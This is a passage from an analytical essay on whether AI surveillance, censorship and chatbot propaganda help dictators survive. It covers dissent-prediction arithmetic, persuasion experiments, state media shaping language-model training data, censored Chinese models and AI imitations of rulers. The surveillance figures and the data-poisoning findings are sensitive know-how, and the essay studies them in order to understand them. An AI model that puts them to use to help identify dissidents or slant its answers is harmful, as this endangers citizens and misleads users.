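Cutting $n$ by a quarter doesn't make him safer if $p$ rises by a third. That could happen if he had been learning from small protests about grievances he could fix, or if he used surveillance as a reason to spend less on welfare. But police who can identify a protest's organisers on its first day may be able to stop it from growing, which would lower $p$ as well. The fall in protests that Frantz and colleagues find suggests that surveillance does more than discourage isolated ones, but it doesn't measure $p$.

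All of these results also reflect older technology. The data on protests and regime collapse end in 2017, and the Chinese data on unrest end in 2020. AI systems can now read and summarise people's messages in full, whereas earlier censors mostly searched for keywords.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system for predicting dissent forces a ruler to choose between two kinds of mistake. With a low threshold for suspicion, the system flags many innocent people, who may come to resent him, while with a high one it misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and think that better AI can shift the tradeoff but not remove it.

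The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If "99% accurate" means that the system correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it will flag an average of 9.9 of the ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

In general, if a share $r$ of the population are threats, and the system flags a share $s$ of them and a share $f$ of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is a threat is

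$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

When $r$ is tiny, the false alarms in the second part of the denominator swamp everything else.

How much this matters depends on what the police do with the list. Investigating 10,000 people for a day each would occupy about 45 officers for a year. A country of one million people with a fairly typical police force would have around 3,000 officers, so it could manage that easily. If the system scanned everyone again each day and produced 10,000 new names each time, investigating them all would take more than three times the entire police force.

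The police also don't have to arrest everyone on the list. They could read the suspects' messages or stop them from buying train tickets to the capital, and most would never know why. False alarms constrain a ruler only if they have consequences for him, and some rulers are willing to punish innocent people on a huge scale. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that China has detained more than a million Uighurs in Xinjiang.

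### How far repeat checks help

A second check can change this arithmetic, though Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can. If another system with the same accuracy checks only the people the first one flagged, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, it will clear 99% of the innocent people among them. A third such check will clear 99% of the innocent people who remain.

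| Checks passed | Real threats still on the list | Innocent people, if errors are independent | Innocent people, if one false alarm in ten fools every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

With independent checks, the police end up with a list of about 11 people, nearly all of them real threats. So the rarity of dissent doesn't by itself prevent accurate prediction.

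Independent checks are hard to achieve, however. Any system that uses the same data may flag a sociology student as an organiser because she reads foreign news, uses encrypted chat and has a friend in prison. Running three systems on her phone records would mostly repeat the same mistake. In the last column of the table, a tenth of the original false alarms are people like her, and about 1,000 of them stay on the list however many checks the police add. A useful second check would need different evidence, such as a conversation with someone who knows her.

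Human review may not supply that evidence, because reviewers often accept the system's output. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including a policing platform in China and the Russian system Sfera. They found that one of the features that enabled abuse was human safeguards that had stopped working because users didn't comply with them. An officer may also think it safer to detain an innocent person than to be the one who released a future rebel.

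Repeat checks also can't recover anyone the first one missed. A careful organiser who leaves his phone at home and speaks in code may look ordinary. If the first system catches only half of such people, five of the ten threats will never reach the second. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also lengthen the list. More capable AI should help, since it can find connections in messages that a keyword search would miss, but it can't analyse conversations that nobody recorded.

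### Known faces and future protesters

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding people whom the state already suspects. To find a known dissident in a railway station, a system only has to compare faces with a photograph. Faces change slowly, and an officer can independently check a match within a minute by asking for identification. Moscow's metro cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019.

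Predicting who will become a dissident is much harder. There are few past examples to learn from, and they include only people the police caught. People change their behaviour once they learn what attracts attention. Local officials may hide trouble to look competent or exaggerate it to look vigilant, and people who fear the state pretend to be loyal. A system trained on the resulting records may mainly reproduce what officials wanted their superiors to believe.

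A deeper difficulty is that most people who join an uprising weren't planning to. Whether a shopkeeper protests may depend on how many of his neighbours are already protesting. A perfect surveillance system would correctly classify him as no threat on Monday, even though by Friday he may be one of 100,000 protesters in a city of a million.

At that point the main problem is the number of suspects rather than false alarms. A 99% accurate system would flag 99,000 of the protesters and about 9,000 other people, so about 92% of those flagged would be protesters. But the police would have about 108,000 people on their list. If they could detain 500 a week, a protester would have at most a one in 200 chance of arrest in the first week.

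Cameras can still help the police identify protesters afterwards, so officers no longer have to catch people on the spot. At 500 a week, they could detain 26,000 people over the following year. Protesters who expect the regime to survive therefore have less reason to feel safe in a crowd than they used to. Being recorded is much less frightening if they expect the regime to fall within days.

### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

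Two large protest movements happened despite some of the world's most extensive surveillance. They show what rulers turned to when surveillance failed, but not how often it works, because an uprising that police prevent at the planning stage usually leaves no public trace.

During the pandemic, China's health-code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Some codes were wrong, and people sent into quarantine often had no explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The depositors were easy to identify because the banks had their names. But the tactic caused a scandal, and protests over the frozen accounts continued that July.

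In November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims. Protests broke out in several cities. They became known as the White Paper protests because people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Most of the protesters had probably never been on a list of dissidents. They needed little secret planning because they shared a grievance that almost everyone understood.

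On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it. The lockdowns were also straining the economy and local administration, so the protests weren't the only reason for the change. But surveillance hadn't prevented the protests, and a concession helped to end them while Xi Jinping and the party stayed in power.

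After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code. Detecting an uncovered head is far easier than predicting a revolt, but so many women were breaking the code that identifying them wasn't enough to make them stop.

In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 of Iran's provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and help from foreign Shia militias. They write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. That figure is very uncertain because the government that did the killing also controlled the hospitals and morgues needed to count the dead.

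The Chinese government could end the lockdowns without threatening its own power. Once it did, most protesters had less reason to return, and the police could pursue a smaller number of people at their own pace. Many of the Iranian protesters wanted the regime gone, so a policy change was unlikely to satisfy them. Iran's rulers already had surveillance cameras, but they still needed thousands of men willing to shoot protesters.

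## Do propaganda and censorship keep rulers in power?

Decades of government control over the news in China and Iran did not prevent the protests of 2022 and 2026, but propaganda and censorship may have prevented others. They could do this by making people think better of the ruler, by convincing people who dislike him that he is too strong to challenge, or by keeping those people from learning how many others agree with them. Even clumsy propaganda that wins no one over could still frighten people.

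### Changing what people believe

To study how censorship affects people's beliefs, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to the ordinary censored internet or to 18 months of free tools for bypassing censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the tools to read foreign news, including through quizzes with small cash prizes.

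Access alone changed almost nothing, with nearly half of the students never using the tools and almost none of the others spending time on blocked news sites. Encouragement raised the time they spent on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid for access themselves.

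The reading made students more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these measures, the median student with both access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. These students didn't become more likely to protest.

They also passed on little of what they learned. If a student knew about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. But if every student also got the encouragement, enough would start reading foreign news for it to reach the whole student population. So censorship works partly because people don't want to read censored news, and it could fail quickly if they started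 wanting to.

Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many recent dictators survive by convincing the public that they are competent, and avoid open violence because it would spoil that image. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, the share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62% for those who took power in the 1980s to 28% for those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for those who took power in the 1970s to 16% for those who took power in the 2000s.

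In this theory, educated insiders can see that the ruler is incompetent, so he has to censor them or buy their silence. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. Such bribery makes a ruler vulnerable to a single leak. In September 2000 a Peruvian channel broadcast a video of Montesinos bribing a congressman, and by the end of November Fujimori had lost the presidency.

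Guriev and Treisman's figures leave out dictators who fell within five years, so the figures can't show that manipulation makes rule last longer. Rulers may prefer manipulation to violence because less violent dictators tend to be safer after leaving office. Of the dictators with no recorded political killings, 36% suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving, compared with 86% of those responsible for more than 10,000 killings a year. A ruler who expects to be safe after leaving has less reason to stay in power.

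### Showing strength

Many Chinese people ridicule the state's main television news programme. But the government's ability to broadcast it across the country every evening at seven may impress even viewers who don't believe any of it.

Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, tested this idea on 598 Chinese internet users in April 2016. Participants read one of three real pieces of propaganda: a poem idolising Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had criticised him, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked state television gala. A control group read none of them.

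Overall, the propaganda worsened people's opinions of the country and its government and made them more interested in moving abroad. It also reduced their willingness to protest by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The report on the gala had no clear effect on opinions of the government, but it seems to have reduced willingness to protest almost as much as the other two reports.

The survey was anonymous, but a reminder of the state's power may have made people more careful about what they admitted, in which case Huang partly measured caution about answering surveys. That caution might still help the ruler, since someone who won't tell an anonymous survey that he would protest is unlikely to tell his neighbours. Huang warns that the strategy could fail in the long run, because people would still have a lower opinion of the regime if its power later weakened.

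### Hiding how many others object

Someone who would join a protest of a million people but not a protest of ten needs to know how many others are coming. Censors who hide that information can prevent a protest without improving anyone's opinion of the ruler.

Chinese censors seem to have had this aim. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13%, usually within a day. King and colleagues identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and the event behind each one. During bursts about protests, or about people who had organised them, the share of posts that censors removed was 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government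 policy, it was 1 point lower.

Censors were no more likely to delete harsh criticism of the state than other posts. On a local site, they deleted posts supporting the environmental activist Chen Fei, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government backed him. They also deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with politics but had set off a rush to buy salt.

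For a follow-up study, *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, researchers set up their own social media site in China and obtained the censorship software that existing sites used. Their results supported the original finding. But in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out that many of the critical posts in the 2013 study appeared while the government was asking the public to criticise its proposals. Unsolicited criticism may have been less safe from censorship.

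King and colleagues show what the censors were trying to prevent, but not whether they succeeded. Research on economic statistics comes closer to measuring whether regimes survive. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland found that autocracies which publish more economic data have more protests and strikes. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) reports that they also found that one standard deviation more disclosure goes with a 38% to 61% higher hazard of democratisation. When bad figures are public, people know that others have seen them too.

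However, *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* also finds that leaders who publish more data are less likely to fall to a coup. The proposed reason is that insiders hesitate to stage a coup if it might set off an uprising that removes them all from power. This is another case in which reducing one risk to a ruler may increase another. Suppose a ruler has a 10% risk of losing power each year, with 2 percentage points coming from democratisation and 6 from coups. Cutting disclosure by one standard deviation would lower his democratisation risk by between 0.6 and 0.8 points, but a rise of about a tenth in his coup risk would cancel most or all of that.

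### How far chatbots shift opinions

Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In British experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's political opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model did.

AI can now persuade people in text conversations better than elite human debaters can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy on a 100-point scale, before and after a text conversation about it. Compared with a chat about something neutral, AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed,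 it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, and any government with enough computing power could do the same.

In the 2025 experiments, only 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. A ruler could try to renew it through a chatbot that people used every day. But these experiments don't show whether the effect would build up over years of such conversations, or whether people would stop responding or become suspicious.

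Distrusting the source of propaganda may do little to protect people from it. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, though the model was the same. Before the debate, participants trusted the "Chinese" chatbot less as a conversation partner, but the label made no reliable difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them. People who have lived under a government's propaganda for decades might react differently to its chatbot.

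AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

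That pattern seems more useful to a protest organiser than to a ruler who wants people to stay at home. However, the study paid participants to take part, and signing a petition in Britain is safe. Persuading sympathisers to risk prison would be much harder.

### State media inside the models

A government can influence chatbots that it doesn't own, because developers train them on text from the internet. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of such text for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who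 excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

The researchers gave a small open model extra training on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When they questioned it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, its answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After training on ten times as many articles, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original called it an autocracy.

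Commercial models show signs of the same influence. In 75% of comparisons, human raters found answers in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than answers in English, Waight and colleagues report on the study's companion website. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. The cross-country comparison can't prove that state media caused this difference, but the training experiment makes that explanation more likely.

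China also controls its own models directly. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the questions and BaiChuan 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that regulation explains much of it.

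Foreign models may also be less likely to help a dictator's opponents. The *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Two of the models refused none of the requests, so an opponent who could choose any model could easily avoid the problem.

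Chatbots could matter a lot in a country like China because most of the students in Chen and Yang's study never went looking for banned news. An uncensored chatbot might include such news when helping with an essay, and so give users the encouragement those students needed. A censored one would leave it out, and its users wouldn't know it was missing.

### From opinions to survival

None of these persuasion experiments measured whether a ruler stayed in power. AI propaganda would save a ruler only if it reached enough people and its effect lasted long enough to keep them from joining a revolt that would otherwise have succeeded.

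People's opinions of a government are a poor guide to whether they will act against it. Chen and Yang's students and Huang's participants came to think worse of the government, but the students were no more willing to protest and Huang's participants were less willing. In the petition experiments, the effects on opinions and on signatures were unrelated. A chatbot might raise a dictator's approval by 13 points without making him safer, or protect him by making resistance seem hopeless without changing his approval.

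The effect on opinions could also be larger or smaller in a dictatorship than in the experiments. A ruler can silence anyone who would argue back, which should make his propaganda more effective. But his citizens have already heard his case many times, so another conversation may add little.

Propaganda also does little to protect rulers from insiders, who were the main danger to past dictators. Ministers and generals can often see the real economic figures and know how the ruler behaves in private. At most, propaganda might make them hesitate to overthrow a ruler who seems popular.

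Time in power could help a ruler by letting him shape what children learn. Chen and Yang cite research in which state indoctrination had lasting effects on people's political attitudes. A ruler who lasts 20 years can educate a whole generation, which a new ruler can't do even with a very good chatbot.

### Why fear keeps rulers ignorant

Fear also makes it harder for a ruler to find out what is going on. People who could go to prison for complaining keep quiet, and officials who could lose their jobs over bad news don't report it. The more he frightens people, the less he can learn from what they tell him, and the more reason he has to worry about what they really think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The same problem applies to insiders, since a general who wants to replace the ruler will praise him as warmly as a loyal one. In Wintrobe's account, dictators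 often overpay their supporters because they can't tell whose loyalty is real.

The economist Timur Kuran calls the public side of this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing support that one doesn't privately feel. If a share $d$ of the population is discontented and a share $f$ of those people hide it, the share who complain openly is

$$d\,(1-f)$$

If 20% of the population is discontented and 95% of them hide it, 1% of the population complains. The same share complains if 60% are discontented and just over 98% of them hide it. So even a ruler who questioned every adult in the country could not tell from their answers whether 20% or 60% were discontented.

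Even a ruler who knew everyone's private opinion could miss a coming revolt. Suppose all 100 people in a town want him gone. One will protest alone. Two will each join once two others are protesting, one will join once three are, and so on up to someone who needs 99. On the first day one man protests, nobody joins him, and the town looks loyal.

Then one of the two people who needed two companions loses her job and decides that one is enough. She joins the man, so the other person who needed two joins them, followed by the one who needed three and eventually the whole town. If everyone had answered a poll honestly, it would have found 100% opposition on both days. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the dissidents who had hoped for them.

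Fear limits what a ruler knows more than censorship does. The government can still read a post about a protest after censors hide it from the public, but not a post that someone was too afraid to write. King and colleagues found that China's government allowed complaints and deleted only calls to gather. A ruler who does this learns more than one who punishes all criticism.

### Could AI tell a ruler what people think?

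AI could help a ruler by reading far more of what people write than any security service could. Chen and Yang cite research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu in which social media posts helped to predict protests, so even older methods may have had some success. AI could also look for discontent in actions that people don't think of as political. In Chen and Yang's experiment, students who had read foreign news were more likely to plan to study abroad, and the few who invested were more likely to report having pulled money out of Chinese shares. A government that can see visa applications and brokerage accounts might notice such changes even if nobody complained.

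The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that censorship and fear distort the data AI learns from, which they call the "authoritarian data problem". Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left protests and similar events largely missing from the Chinese text available for training. A government could partly solve this by archiving what its censors delete, but the archive wouldn't contain what people were afraid to write. Visa applications would also become less informative once people learned that applying made the police suspicious.

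Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warn that AI could make a dictator more confident in his own mistakes. The study of state media in training data suggests one way this could happen. If a ruler asks about public opinion using a model trained on his own propaganda, it may repeat his slogans in what looks like independent analysis. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that private firms selling AI to the government may exaggerate its reliability. A ruler who was unsure of his support might make concessions early, but he might wait until it was too late if the model's answers convinced him he was popular.

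AI will probably be better at finding grievances than at predicting revolts. People in many dictatorships will complain about bad roads or a corrupt mayor, and a ruler who learns of these problems can fix them. However, leaders tend to deliver less the longer they rule. Revolts are harder to predict because one person's change of mind can set them off.

Researchers could test how far the data problem limits AI. If Yang and Roberts are right, AI's estimates of discontent should become less accurate as repression tightens, and more data of the same kind shouldn't help much. Researchers could check the estimates against the results of an honestly counted secret ballot. If a fallen regime's files contained forecasts that its security service made before the uprising, they could check those too.

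A more direct test would use collections like the one King and colleagues built, which include posts that censors later deleted. Researchers could train one model on all the posts and another only on those that survived, then compare how well each predicted the next month's protests. If the first model did better, the gap would show how much accuracy a ruler loses by deleting posts without keeping copies. If both models did well even where repression was harsh, the argument that fear hides discontent from AI would be much weaker. If both did badly there but well in freer places, keeping a better archive wouldn't be enough to fix the ruler's predictions.

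## Death, succession, foreign force and money

Even a ruler who could forecast every protest would still grow old, be vulnerable to foreign forces, and have to pay the people who keep him in power. Cameras, drones and propaganda do little to solve these problems directly.

### When a dictator dies

Death accounts for a larger share of exits the longer dictators rule. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how leaders of dictatorships other than monarchies left power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, revolts ousted 24% and coups 10%. Among personalist rulers who had lasted that long and were at least 65, half died in office. These groups are small, because the dataset has only 181 leaders.

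A leader's death rarely brings down his regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) covers the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and concludes that the advanced age of many dictators offers little hope of political change. The two political scientists summarize the main figures in *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

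| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |

The contrast is large partly because many of the other exits were coups and revolts, whose leaders often want to end the regime as well. An ordinary year is a fairer comparison. If regimes with a median life of 14 years faced a constant risk of falling, about 5% would fall each year and 78% would survive any five years. After a leader's death, 13% of regimes fell within about a year, but only about 3% a year fell over the next four. A dictator's death therefore seems to bring one dangerous year, after which his regime does about as well as average.

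When a ruler dies in office, the ministers and generals around him are those who chose not to overthrow him, and agreeing quickly on a successor protects their privileges. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite smoothly installed the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. Agreement is harder in highly personalised dictatorships. About 22% of them collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of more institutionalised ones.

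A ruler can be fairly confident that his party will govern after him, but much less confident that it will keep his policies. Repression, for example, tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler leaves, as it did in the Soviet Union after Stalin.

### Why a dying ruler is in danger

For the leader himself, the political danger comes before he dies, when his supporters can no longer count on future rewards.

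Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, build a theory on this. Suppose a leader needs the support of a share $w$ of the people who could support him, and has a chance $h$ of living through the next period. If he is well established and lives, he keeps his present supporters. If he dies or a rival overthrows him, the new leader picks his own, and each present supporter has only a chance $w$ of a place. Staying loyal therefore raises a supporter's chance of keeping his rewards by

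$$[h + (1-h)w] - w = h(1-w)$$

If a healthy ruler needs the backing of one in ten potential supporters, staying loyal raises a current supporter's chance of future rewards by 90 percentage points. If the ruler has an even chance of dying soon, loyalty raises that chance by only 45 points, so a rival can win his supporters over with a much smaller bribe.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked up the causes of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. Insiders would probably notice cancer, but couldn't foresee a sudden infection. In the year a leader died of a chronic illness, his risk of removal by domestic opponents was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For leaders who died of other natural causes, the risk was about two and a half times that of a healthy leader.

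The theory predicts that gap, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. The data include democracies, and the effect isn't clearly stronger in autocracies. For coups and revolts alone, the effect of chronic illness falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Losing power may also hasten a sick leader's death, which would make illness look more politically dangerous than it is.

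Economic growth was about two percentage points higher in chronically ill leaders' final year, perhaps because they were spending more to keep their supporters. This finding counts against the main rival explanation, that sick leaders fell because they governed badly, which fits the evidence less well. If it were right, growth should have slowed as they approached death.

A sick ruler's best defence is to keep his illness secret, and Karimov's government tried hard to hide his condition. The Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines were both seriously ill when their supporters stopped defending them. The calm that usually follows a death in office may be partly a selection effect, because a sick ruler whose insiders desert him early is likely to lose power before he dies.

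### The danger of naming an heir

Naming a successor should reassure supporters, because they can expect the regime to keep rewarding them. But the heir then gains from removing the ruler early, and his position attracts allies who could help him do it. The political scientist John Herz described this conflict in 1952, and researchers call it the crown-prince problem.

Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to keep some power when he handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019. After 29 years in office, he stepped down as president but continued to chair the Security Council. When mass protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies, including the head of intelligence.

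An heir can also provoke others who wanted the job. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, when he seemed to be preparing his wife Grace to succeed him. Hosni Mubarak's plans for his son Gamal divided Egypt's elite before the 2011 uprising.

A formal model in *Last step to the throne* suggests that a ruler and his heir are most likely to clash midway through their relationship. By then the heir has become powerful, and the ruler still expects to live long enough to make replacing the heir worthwhile. Near the end of his life, the ruler has less reason to replace him.

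### Sons, brothers and parties

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that the safest heir is a son, because a son is young enough to wait for his father to die. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him, forced him out or killed him in a civil war.

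| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elites elect the monarch | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Next brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Stable kingdoms may have found primogeniture easier to adopt, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same state. The yearly risk of deposition was still about two thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Kings succeeded by their brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by their sons. That comparison is partly circular, though, since rebels who depose a king seldom crown his son. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book on 27 monarchies,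 reports that primogeniture also went with fewer civil wars over the succession.

Primogeniture may also have helped states to last. Of the 19 that used it throughout their existence, ten survived to the end of the period, and foreign enemies conquered only one of the others. None of the 11 states that used only the other two rules survived, and foreign enemies conquered nine of them. But many of those nine lay in the path of the Ottoman Empire, so geography may explain much of the difference.

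Hereditary succession in autocracies was extremely rare between 1946 and 2015, according to a 2017 seminar notice from the New Economic School in Moscow for Anne Meng's paper “Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession”. Meng also found that having a ruling party didn't strongly predict a peaceful handover. In African autocracies, constitutional rules seemed to matter more. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) reports that peaceful transitions were more likely where the constitution named the vice-president as successor. A vice-president already has money and allies, so other factions are less likely to challenge him.

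Some parties have managed succession well. Mexico's ruling party transferred the presidency peacefully 11 times between 1934 and 2000. Each president chose his successor from the cabinet, kept several contenders under consideration, and revealed his choice so late that the losers had no time to organise. This kept the regime in power for decades, but every president had to leave after six years.

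It is less clear that succession rules protect the ruler who adopts them. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) finds that these rules protect dictators from coup attempts, because some ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, suspects instead that only rulers who are already secure can risk having an heir. He estimated the yearly risk of a coup in 103 countries and found that autocracies at higher risk were less likely to have a vice-president. But the same correlation would appear if vice-presidents prevented coups, so it can't show by itself which explanation is right.

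### Could AI replace the heir?

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. An AI imitation of a ruler, treatments for ageing and AI-enforced institutions would preserve different things, and none of them exists in a form that could keep a regime going.

| Remedy | What exists in late 2026 | What it would preserve |
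|---|---|---|
| Treatments that stop ageing | None that work in people | The leader, and his regime for as long as he kept power |
| An AI trained to imitate the ruler | Software that copies a person's voice, face and style, but doesn't govern | His goals, if the copy is accurate, and perhaps his regime |
| AI institutions that enforce his goals | AI that helps officials, but no system that can overrule a government | His goals, and perhaps the regime's rules, whoever leads |

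Longer life would help keep supporters loyal, because $h$ would stay close to 1. But it would take away the heir's reason to be patient. A prince who is 22 years younger than his father can expect to inherit eventually. If neither of them aged, he could take the throne only if his father died in an accident, stepped down or lost power. Every other ambitious insider would be in the same position. According to *Last step to the throne*, a ruler has less reason to fight his heir in the last years of his life, but a ruler who didn't age would never reach those years.

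An AI imitation of the ruler might solve the crown-prince problem, since he could keep it switched off until he died. If his supporters believed it would keep them in their posts, their loyalty would no longer depend on his health. But if the imitation were convincing, insiders could kill him and use it to go on issuing orders in his name.

After his death, they would have to agree on which copy was authentic and whether to obey it. Whoever controlled the computers could alter the copy or switch it off, and so would be the real successor. Stalin's copies avoid this problem only because they also run the army and the police. That would require reliable automated forces, which no ruler yet has.

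Existing imitations depend on people in much the same way. In 2024 politicians in an Indian party, the DMK, decided what an AI imitation of their former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018, would say, and had it praise the work of his son, the chief minister of Tamil Nadu.

AI institutions wouldn't depend on any particular heir, but they could restrict the ruler. If he couldn't override them, he couldn't change course later. If he kept the power to override them, anyone who took his place would have it too. In 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, but the government that appointed it can also dismiss it. An AI institution meant to outlast its founder would need protection from dismissal by later governments, as well as the stable goals that *AGI and Lock-in* discusses.

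MacAskill also suggests that rulers might one day choose the preferences of new AI citizens, and even of children, so that they want the regime to continue. This could preserve a ruler's goals through many changes of leader. Developers can already shape how an AI behaves, but nobody can choose people's preferences in this way.

### Removal by foreign powers

Foreign powers directly remove few leaders. Such removals account for 2.2% of all exits in the data Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use, which run to 2016, and 8.1% of exits in the systems where leaders need the fewest supporters. In those systems, 13% of leaders died in office, and 46% lost power irregularly to domestic opponents.

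Outside powers have removed several prominent leaders since then. In August 2025 an Israeli air strike killed Ahmed al-Rahawi, the prime minister of the Houthi government that controls much of northern Yemen. Rahawi's deputy took over his duties, and the government's real ruler, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, survived.

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, and the ruling party stayed in government. She soon began to cooperate with the US government over oil.

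On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed Ali Khamenei, who had led the country since 1989. In March the clerics who choose the supreme leader picked his son Mojtaba, even though their regime had come to power by overthrowing a hereditary monarchy.

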